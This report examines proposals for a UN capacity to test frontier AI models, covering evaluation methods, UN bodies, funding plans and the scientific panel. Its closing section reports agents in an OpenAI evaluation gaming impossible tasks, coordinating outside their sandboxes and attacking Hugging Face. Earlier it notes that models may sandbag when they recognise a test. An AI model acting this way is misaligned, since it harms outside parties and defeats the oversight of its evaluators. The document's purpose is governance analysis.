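# Proposals for a United Nations capacity to test frontier AI models

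## What testing a frontier model means, and which UN bodies deal with AI

Proposals for a United Nations capacity to test frontier AI models would give the UN, or an institution under its authority, the staff, computers and access it needs to find out for itself what the most capable AI systems can do. The UN bodies that deal with AI now work mostly from evidence that companies, governments and universities produce. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), written by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, put forward a first set of institutional plans. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan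 Times, 2026), the leaders had in mind a UN-backed body that would set safety standards. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework by 2027, backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

A body can set standards or provide oversight without running tests, but whether it runs them determines most of its cost and much of what it can learn.

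### What an evaluation involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. New models keep overtaking old ones, so testing has to be repeated. Evaluating a model means running it on designed tasks to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The simplest evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95%, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Once every strong model scores near the top, a benchmark no longer shows which is stronger. The answers may also have been in the models' training data. Evaluators have therefore moved towards tasks that a model has to carry out, which cost more to build.

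A typical test is a hacking exercise. The evaluators build a small network of simulated computers with no outside connection, plant weaknesses in it and hide a file on the innermost machine. They give the model a command line on the outermost machine and tell it to fetch the file. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model has the file or has used up its allowance of compute (time on the specialised processors that AI models run on). The evaluators record how many steps of the route the model completes and in what share of its attempts.

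If the model stops at the fourth step every time, it may have reached the limit of its ability, or the evaluators may have given it too little to work with. So they rewrite the instructions, add a program for scanning networks, let the model keep notes, allow more attempts, and perhaps train it further on similar exercises. Getting a model to show its full ability in this way is called elicitation, and it can change the result a great deal. The number of attempts matters on its own, because a model that reaches the file in one try out of ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a real attacker can often try again. Evaluators can therefore treat success in the exercise as good evidence of ability, but they learn very little from failure after weak elicitation.

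A low score can have other causes. The model's safeguards may have made it refuse, in which case the test measured the safeguards and not the skill. The model may also have recognised the test. The Panel warns that models able to do this could underperform on dangerous tasks, whether or not a human tells them to. To tell these causes apart, evaluators may want a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a record of its reasoning, or readings of its internal activity. What they get depends on developer access, meaning what the developer lets them use. This can range from the public interface to internal documents and the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough computers can run them.

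The sealed environment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. According to *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital office (ODET), the brief treats the break-in as a warning of one way people could lose control of AI, through capable agents whose goals conflict with human intentions. A UN laboratory that ran such evaluations would face the same risk.

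### Five levels of technical ability

Public bodies differ in how close they come to a test of this kind. The table separates five levels.

| Level | What the body does | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises published research | Scientists who can judge the studies; a secretariat | What is publicly known, and where experts disagree |
| 2 | Questions developers and checks their reports | Staff who have worked on evaluations; a right, or an agreement, to get answers | Whether a developer's conclusions follow from the evidence it hands over |
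| 3 | Commissions tests from others | A budget; staff who can specify a test and recognise a bad one; a contractor with access | An answer to a question the body chose, as reliable as the contractor |
| 4 | Runs its own tests | Engineers, compute, private test material, developer access | A first-hand result that the body can repeat and defend |
| 5 | Verifies that states or companies keep their obligations | An agreed obligation; rights of inspection; a procedure for breaches | Whether a party has done what it undertook to do |

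For the hacking exercise, a level 1 body can read only what somebody has published. A level 2 body can ask the developer how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had and whether anyone tried further training, and can compare the answers with the logs. This catches careless or inflated claims, but it will seldom reveal that the developer skipped a test or left a result out of the file.

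For some questions, Level 3 lets a body commission tests cheaply without having its own laboratory. But a buyer who has never elicited a model's abilities will have trouble telling whether the contractor did so properly, because a poorly run test can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one. To commission tests well, the body needs a few people who could have run them.

Most people mean Level 4 when they talk about a testing capacity. To illustrate its scale, this report uses a hypothetical UN team, the "example unit", which would test six new frontier models a year for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and report on each within 30 days of getting access. Nobody has proposed this team, but its costs can represent those of a modest real one. Its findings would hold only for the model versions it received and the conditions it tested.

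Level 5, verification, differs in kind from the rest. It checks whether a state or company has kept to an agreed obligation, whereas evaluation measures what a model can do, and a body may be good at one but have no means of doing the other. An inspector might need to establish that the model on sale is the one that passed the test, or that a company has not trained another in secret, and a hacking exercise would settle neither point. If the obligation is only to file a safety report by a certain date, a clerk can verify it. Level 5 always needs an obligation precise enough for a breach to be recognisable.

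### The UN bodies that deal with AI

Five parts of the UN system do most of the general work on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, has 40 experts. Its work is level 1, since it assesses existing research and reports once a year, with shorter briefs in between.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with 163 countries present according to UN ODET, and will next meet in New York in May 2027. Its outputs are summaries by the co-chairs and contributions to wider UN processes, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. It does not cover military uses of AI.

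The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is part of the UN Secretariat and has existed under that name since January 2025. It coordinates digital policy across the UN system, advises the UN's leadership and runs the Panel's secretariat. In May 2026 it opened an "AI Governance for Humanity Lab" in Valencia. The work described in UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) is building networks, comparing national policies and devising new tools for cooperation, rather than engineering.

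The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, writes technical standards, trains officials and runs the AI for Good summits. ITU (2025) counted more than 470 of its standards on AI, published or in preparation. One standard, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), describes how to assess a foundation model, which is a model with broad training that people can adapt to many uses. The tester analyses the requirements, prepares an environment and data, runs the model, analyses the results and may publish them. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, the dimensions assessed include functionality, accuracy, reliability, security and interactivity. These read more like a purchaser's checklist than a search for dangerous abilities. ITU says the standard is meant to guide industry in testing and selecting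 products, and it leaves others to run the tests.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, works on AI ethics. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and UNESCO (2025) reports that over 70 countries are carrying out its "readiness assessment". Each assessment evaluates a country. Kenya's, for instance, found that 17% of the rural population had internet connections, compared with 44% in towns, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

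None of the five lists testing frontier models in its account of its own work. The omission is not a formal denial, and smaller UN institutes may have run their own experiments, but it would be odd to leave out a standing programme.

UNESCO has come nearest to testing a frontier model. *Challenging systematic prejudices*, from the UK National Commission for UNESCO, summarises a study of bias against women and girls in text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. A research centre under UNESCO's auspices led the study with outside experts, according to GCG, an AI governance centre that contributed to it. The study resembles level 3, but it needed no special access because anyone could use ChatGPT and the other two models had published weights. GPT-2 dated from 2019 and was years behind the frontier. The UN's computing centre has also announced a "playbook" with the non-profit Humane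 Intelligence for assessing models, aimed at the AI that UN organisations themselves use (UNICC, 2024).

### The gap, and the argument over who should fill it

The Panel reported in July 2026 that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic". Companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Independent third parties carry out assessments in the pharmaceutical and aircraft industries, but the Panel concludes that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

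One argument for a UN capacity is that a tester should not depend on the firm whose product it tests. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea without offering much detail. But independence from companies does not require the UN, because a national AI institute (a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute) can also provide it.

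A reason more specific to the UN is that it could test models independently of the two leading states. By the Panel's figures for 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. A government such as Kenya's or Indonesia's may hesitate to rely on American or Chinese assurances about whether one of their models is dangerous, and could trust a UN result more. But both powers are member states and would have a say in any testing body's mandate and budget, so the body's rules would have to protect its independence.

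Countries with no safety institute may have needs that the existing testers overlook. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and the Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money services in local languages. A tester in London or San Francisco might not think to look for it. To address such gaps, the Panel suggests building national and regional safety institutes and seconding technical staff to regulators. It also recommends a UN platform, but for dialogue among developers, states and scientists.

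The main doubt about a UN laboratory is that it would duplicate existing institutes, which already have engineers and working relations with developers. A new entrant would compete for both. The institutes have also begun to cooperate. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* gives the example of Japan and the United Kingdom jointly testing whether models' guardrails hold up outside English. It also says that several laboratories run in-depth safety evaluations, but their protocols are rarely compatible and their data seldom leave the organisation that produced them. It points to an initiative by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI that would link existing laboratories under a common protocol and add capacity only where it is missing, so that a test run in Nairobi would carry equal weight in New York. It sees ITU's role as bringing the parties together.

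That is a serious objection to a UN team repeating a hacking exercise that a national institute ran the month before. It has less force when results are disputed, or when the only institute with access answers to the government of the country whose companies built the model, because a second test by someone with less at stake is then worth paying for. It barely applies to levels 2 and 3, where the UN would question existing testers or buy their services. UN officials have so far been cautious. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that they presented the Dialogue as a complement to existing initiatives, with no ambition to centralise governance.

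## What the 2024 advisory report proposed: a network, a fund and no agency

That reluctance to centralise goes back to advice the UN received in 2024. Guterres had convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. The resulting United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, instead made seven recommendations for lighter institutions.

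Five of the seven bear on testing. The other two, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a framework for training data, do so only indirectly.

| Proposed body | Function closest to testing | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | An annual report "surveying AI-related capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties" | 1 |
| Standards exchange | A register of "applicable standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems" | None: it would list methods for testers elsewhere |
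| Capacity-development network | "Sandboxes to test potential AI solutions and learn by doing" | 4, but for local products, with the users as testers |
| Global fund | "Sandboxes and benchmarking and testing tools" | None of its own: it would pay for the tools |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support for talks on "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" | None: it would serve the other bodies |

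The Advisory Body modelled the panel partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and runs no experiments. The General Assembly kept to that model. According to South Centre (2026), the AI panel's mandate is to produce assessments "synthesizing and analyzing existing research". The Advisory Body had gone one step further, suggesting that the panel might commission research on whether AI was approaching the point at which states would need an agency. If that research included new tests, it would be level 3 work on a small scale. But the Advisory Body placed it within a series of quarterly research digests, so it probably had literature reviews in mind.

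The standards exchange was a response to the rapid growth in AI standards. By the Advisory Body's count, the main international standards organisations had 3 in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024, but words such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definition. A register of standards would not run any tests, but it could make other people's results comparable. In a hacking exercise, a common standard might fix the number of attempts a model gets and require the tester to list the tools supplied. Without one, low scores reported in Tokyo and London may come from different tests. The Advisory Body wanted the UN to act only as a forum for such standards for the time being. It added that, later, formal safety standards "could serve as the basis for monitoring and verification".

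The report proposed a small AI office to coordinate its other initiatives. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) now does much of this work. Testers could use an agreed risk threshold to decide what to look for, but the proposed office would have had no way to measure a model against it.

### How the network and the fund would work

The Advisory Body started from developing countries' shortage of computing power. It found that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. It knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million renting chips for a single three-month training run, many times what owning them would have cost.

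The Advisory Body proposed sharing existing resources through a capacity-development network. UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, would offer expertise, compute and training data to people who lack them. Centres with large computing clusters would reserve some time on them, and the AI office would help match applicants with that time. A research team in a country with few computers could then book a slot, bring its own data and adapt an existing model to a local purpose, such as advice on crops. The team would next test the product in a sandbox, a controlled setting for supervised trials before public use. Financial and medical regulators already run such sandboxes. The Advisory Body also wanted the centres to include risk assessment and safety testing in their training, so that people would learn to check AI systems as they learned to build them.

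Centres could specialise, for example with one training officials, another hosting a sandbox and a third running a cluster. The Advisory Body named a Swiss initiative, the International Computation and AI Network, as a possible starting point, along with two centres of expertise that already worked with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. It argued that time-sharing made economic sense because institutions build their clusters for peak demand and leave them partly idle at other times, while the hardware goes out of date. It also acknowledged that different kinds of hardware do not work together easily and that urgent jobs such as weather forecasting must keep priority.

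The Advisory Body called this arrangement a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory, but the machines would stay where they were and users elsewhere would be given access to them. It described the network as "a catalyser of national and regional capabilities" and ruled out making it "a concentrator of hardware, talent and data", though a laboratory for testing frontier models would need to concentrate at least some of all three.

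The global fund would pay for much of this. It would collect money and gifts in kind from governments, companies and foundations, under a board drawn from these groups, civil society and UN agencies. It would use them to provide shared compute, testing tools, data sets and a repository of models. The Advisory Body envisaged "relatively modest" sums, enough for a basic cluster to train small and medium-sized models, such as one for teaching farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

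The description of the fund mentions testing mainly in one phrase. It says the fund could provide a "governance stack" for "security and safety testing", which would spread good practice and reduce "the burden of validation for small users". The Advisory Body did not list what the stack would contain. In software, a stack is a set of programs that work together in layers, so this one might include ready-made benchmarks, a tool that attacks a product to find its weak points, and a template for reporting the results. A start-up with five employees could use these instead of writing its own.

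The Advisory Body wanted the fund to put "a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum that every country could count on. It said it did not intend the fund "to guarantee access to compute resources and capabilities" that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain.

### Whether either could examine a frontier model

Suppose a health ministry in Senegal wants to know whether a chatbot gives correct vaccination advice in Wolof. A regional centre with a sandbox, a few trained staff and some local nurses could find out, and the Advisory Body had this kind of work in mind. Testing a frontier model for cyber or biological risk means finding out what the model can do, whoever uses it, rather than whether a particular product works in a particular place. That requires the four things listed for level 4: engineers, compute, private test material and developer access.

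Compute is the smallest obstacle of the four. Running a finished model takes far less of it than training one, and when the developer hosts the model, the developer's own machines do most of the computing. A medium-sized cluster could hold many open-weight models, and a centre with a few capable engineers could test one on a hacking exercise. The recommendations do not forbid this. But time-sharing suits a researcher who can wait for a slot better than a team with a deadline. The example unit, with six models to test a year and 30 days for each, could not spend half of that time waiting for weather forecasts and crop models to finish.

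The network's courses would also not have prepared people to test frontier models. They were meant to teach officials, students, young researchers and social entrepreneurs to use AI well and govern it. Testing requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, and people learn this specialised skill by running evaluations of strong models. The proposed fellowships, which would have placed promising individuals in universities or technology companies, might have produced a few people with this skill over several years.

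The Advisory Body wanted the network to be "open and collaborative". Openness helps with most of the network's purposes, but evaluators have to keep some test tasks secret so that they stay out of models' training data. A network could keep these tasks private alongside its public tools, but it would need secure premises and rules about who may see them, and the recommendations provide for neither.

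The decisive gap is that neither body would have had a right to obtain a developer's unreleased model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or records of the model's reasoning. The fund's design might have weakened its position further, since technology companies were to donate computing time and sit on the board. That arrangement is sensible for developing an agricultural chatbot, but a tester who examined a donor's flagship model on the donor's chips would depend on the same goodwill that the Panel complained about in 2026.

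The network and the fund could have helped countries test products in local use. They could also have examined open-weight models after release, with some effort, but they offered no way to test closed models before release.

### Why the Advisory Body stopped short of an agency

The Advisory Body gave two reasons for not recommending an agency. Its consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement". Member states also had little appetite "for an expensive new organization". The body preferred measures that the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

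The point about appetite probably described accurately what governments were willing to do in 2024. The other reason is weaker. The Advisory Body's terms of reference covered the functions and form of an agency, so it could have made the case itself or shown in detail why the case failed. It offered only some reflections, mostly on how poorly comparisons with nuclear, aviation and physics bodies fit AI.

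Those reflections do list possible tasks for an agency: set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. An agency with these tasks would largely be a level 5 institution. The 2024 plan therefore had a panel at level 1 and a possible later inspectorate at level 5, with almost nothing in between for frontier models. Yet an inspectorate would need people who can question a developer's engineers and recognise a poor test, and it would be hard to recruit and train them all after a crisis had begun. A body can also start on levels 2 and 3 by agreement with developers, without enforcement powers. The Advisory Body passed over these cheaper options because it treated the choice as one between light coordination and a full agency.

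It did leave the question open. States might need a stronger institution, it wrote, if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". It gave three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which it said the systems of 2024 did not show.

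It also warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, states that waited for a threat to appear might respond too late.

### How the conditions look in 2026

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face bears most directly on the threshold about uncontrollable systems, and the Panel read it as a warning about loss of control. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres said that systems had behaved in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Advisory Body wrote only of a "prospect", so a government could reasonably say that events in 2026 have met this threshold.

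A sceptic would answer that agents can escape one poorly secured test and still be far from uncontainable, and that better engineering might prevent another escape. That is a fair reading of "uncontainable", but it gives little weight to "prospect". The wording sets the threshold so low that people who already feared a loss of control in 2024 could have said it was met then, so it is a poor trigger for a decision.

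The same incident suggests that the threshold about tracing has not been crossed, because everyone knows whose agents were involved. Someone who believes that states have crossed it would have to point to modified copies of open-weight models in unknown hands, which also existed in 2024. The Advisory Body neither defined superintelligence nor said how to detect it. The best models now score near the maximum on the GPQA Diamond science test, and the heads of the leading laboratories have called for slower development. Some governments will take this as a sign of superintelligence, while others will reply that answering hard exam questions is different from exceeding human ability in general.

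Settling such a dispute requires measuring what the models can do. The Advisory Body made the decision on whether to create an agency depend partly on these capabilities, but its plan left the UN to rely on developers and national institutes for information about them.

The general condition, that risks become more serious and more concentrated, has supporters at the top of the UN. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", and that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. One can object that AI was already concentrated in 2024, and that the Advisory Body had written about the disproportionate power of a handful of technology companies. The seriousness of the incidents has changed more than the number of firms behind them.

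Support among member states is harder to judge. During the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, against three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The call by 21 countries for mandatory testing came in the same month. But a leader can mention AI in a speech without committing to anything, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, seems unpersuaded. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported the disagreement between Guterres and the American president in mid-September. States' response to the smaller request that the Advisory Body did make, for a fund, is a better guide to what they will pay for.

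### The fund from 2024 to 2026

Member states responded cautiously to the proposed fund in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy they adopted in September 2024. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity, taking the Advisory Body's proposal into account, and to submit them to the General Assembly, but they did not create a fund. The UN's tracker lists one milestone for this objective, the submission of the resulting report, and marks it completed.

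That report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), was the first to put a figure on the fund, an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. It sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, which has hardly any computing, data or trained staff, to tier 4, whose companies build large models. Over two to four years, the money would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or ministries have basic computers and are trying out a few applications. The fund would concentrate on these two lowest tiers because private investors see too little return there.

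Guterres argued that existing funding did not reach many of the poorest states. African leaders had announced a $60 billion fund in early 2025, and the European Union had announced €200 billion of investment. But several of the recent announcements did not identify a source for the money, and even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

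Governments and foundations would supply the core of the new fund. One of the more inventive options was a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The precedent was a charge on airline tickets that finances Unitaid, a global health organisation, and has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, an average of a little over $130 million a year. At that pace, a voluntary AI contribution would take more than seven years to raise $1 billion, the bottom of the target range.

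Another option was to copy the vaccine bonds that support Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor countries sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The bonds make money available sooner, but only after governments have committed to provide it. Creditors could also cancel debts on condition that the debtor invests the same amount in AI.

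The most important change for testing between the two documents is that the later one no longer lists testing tools as a separate item. In 2024 the Advisory Body included "benchmarking and testing tools" among the things the fund would buy. In 2025 the minimum that the fund would provide consisted of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and international cooperation. Officials could still learn to assess AI systems under the heading of skills, and the proposal mentions "safe experimentation", but a ministry choosing between a computer cluster and an evaluation team would find the cluster much easier to justify under these terms. The example unit would take only a small part of a billion-dollar fund, but it would fall outside the fund's purpose because it would serve all countries at once and raise none of them from tier 0 to tier 1.

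Two years after the Advisory Body reported, the fund was still a proposal. In its account of the Bridgetown summit, allAfrica described it as something Guterres "has proposed". There appears to be no published figure for money pledged or received. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pursuing the fund.

### The network and the regional chip pools

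The network has done somewhat better, perhaps because joining it commits a government to very little. In 2025 Guterres invited states to set up centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. By the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*: six in Africa (Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa), five in Asia (China, India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia), two in the Americas (Brazil and Trinidad and Tobago) and one in Europe (Slovakia). Saudi Arabia and Kenya had started the effort with a joint call at the General Assembly.

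The list covers most regions of the world, as the Advisory Body wanted. It does not include the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, or the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute focuses on testing them. China, which also has leading developers, is a member. Nominations give the network an address and a contact person but little information about equipment, so each institution may have a large computing cluster or none.

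Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would use the pools to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. The pools resemble the Advisory Body's time-shared clusters, but put more emphasis on buying chips and less on using idle ones.

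A pool of chips would be worth having for testing because evaluators could run open-weight models on it without sending prompts to a foreign company. This matters when the prompts contain patients' details or a government's secret test questions. The pool's usefulness would depend on rules that nobody has written yet, above all on whether evaluators could reserve chips at short notice. If companies donated the chips, the contract would also have to bar them from seeing what testers run or withdrawing the chips after an unwelcome result. These terms are easier to obtain when a pool opens than to add later.

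### The Panel's brief and testing in local languages

The day before the summit, the Panel published a thematic brief on building AI capacity. It found that countries can build capacity in several ways and need not develop frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that a country can adapt an open-weight model at modest cost with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The Panel judged that investment in data has the highest reuse value, although funding for it is the scarcest. That finding is slightly at odds with the call for GPU pools, because a country with chips but no data in its own languages has little to run on them that it could not rent elsewhere.

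UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, also gives countries a reason to test models themselves. It says that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and it discusses the weaker safeguards that the Panel had already described. It lists the ability to evaluate AI systems among the factors that determine whether a country benefits from them. According to The Next Web (2026), the Panel had warned in July that poorer nations might be unable to "build, inspect, or audit" the systems they depend on.

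The Panel points to an evaluation set made with native speakers. The team would first decide what to test, for example whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud. Native speakers would then write the requests as people in their country would phrase them, since a translation from English misses slang, local institutions and the names of mobile-money services. The team would submit the same requests in the local language and in English, several times each. Speakers of both languages would grade the replies without knowing which model produced them, and the team would compare the refusal rates.

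Such a test can be small. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 200 fraudulent requests in English and 80% of 200 equivalent ones in a local language. If the requests are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points (√(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.032). The 15-point gap is more than four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A university department with a grant to pay graders could run this test through the public interface, without special access or a computing cluster.

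The result can matter well beyond the country that produced it. If a safeguard fails in Hausa or a Caribbean creole, a fraudster in Paris can exploit the failure with a translation program. Local testing of this kind therefore also tests the frontier model itself. A network of centres in 14 countries would have an advantage in this work over a laboratory in London, which would struggle to find graders for all the languages. This is probably the strongest technical argument for building on the existing network.

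Guterres took up the theme in Bridgetown. According to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), he asked for stronger national abilities to check that AI systems run safely in local settings, and for comparable assessments and common terms so that countries can use each other's findings. Making assessments comparable will take deliberate effort. If Kenya's team allows one attempt per request and Vietnam's allows ten, or if their graders disagree about what counts as a refusal, their results cannot be compared directly. The standards exchange could have settled such details, and ITU's standards work may still do so.

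Language testing covers only part of what the example unit would examine. It checks whether safeguards work and answers are accurate, but a model that refuses every dangerous request in 50 languages may still be able to break into a network once someone removes its safeguards. Testers who use the public interface start after release, when millions of people may already be using the model. If they find a failure, the developer can fix it in the version it hosts, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

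## What the scientific panel can assess without a laboratory

The scientific panel that the Advisory Body proposed now exists, unlike the global fund. It published a general report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief, on a serious incident at OpenAI, in September. The brief is a good indication of how much a UN body can assess from evidence collected by others.

### Mandate and means

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gives the Panel 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They choose the subjects of their thematic briefs. Their annual report on existing research must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can write that safeguards lag behind capabilities but cannot tell governments to make testing compulsory.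 Military AI is outside the Panel's remit. It would be harder to exclude from laboratory testing, because a model that can break into a company's network can probably break into a defence ministry's too.

The resolution gives the Panel no right to test or obtain a model, or to demand documents from a company or government. It doesn't forbid testing, but its reference to existing research leaves little room for it. The Panel may "consult informally with external experts", so its members can question an engineer at OpenAI, but the engineer doesn't have to answer.

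The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", which means without new money, and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and in public. The known donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel named these donors without giving amounts or conditions. There also appears to be no published budget. ODET's secretariat for the Panel includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

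At an Assembly meeting in June, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, asked states to keep paying for its members to meet in person (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). He thought their April meeting in Madrid was vital to the first report. The panel has to appeal for money even to hold meetings, so it is far from being able to run a test laboratory.

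### The first report and its evidence

The Panel was appointed in February 2026 and had about five months to write the *Preliminary Report*. Its members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and most attended two or three meetings a week. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, so states were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it exists.

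The Panel had complained that developers largely test their own models. Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, and that it didn't explain how it accounted for this. A security blogger gave an example in flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cite two Anthropic pages and a blog post from Mozilla, a participant in Anthropic's project. The blogger calls this an integrity failure, which seems too harsh because there may be little else to cite when a developer gives a model only to chosen partners. But the Panel could have marked such claims as coming from interested parties.

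The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, also blurred the distinction between reviewing evidence and verifying it when he called the report's findings on AI and inequality "independently verified" in a UN press release. Forty independent experts had read the evidence and broadly agreed on it, but they had not measured anything themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use tools and act without a person directing each step. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a design oversight. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway and found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

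Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Scientific American reported that the damage initially disclosed was limited to several credentials and a small set of internal data that the intruder had reached, with no sign of changes to the public models Hugging Face hosts.

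The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. According to the page that introduces it, the brief drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. The Panel interviewed no agents and ran no experiments. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a Global Issues report on the brief, gives the same counts of agents and messages as METR.

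In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel wrote that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio said that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system rather than a laboratory.

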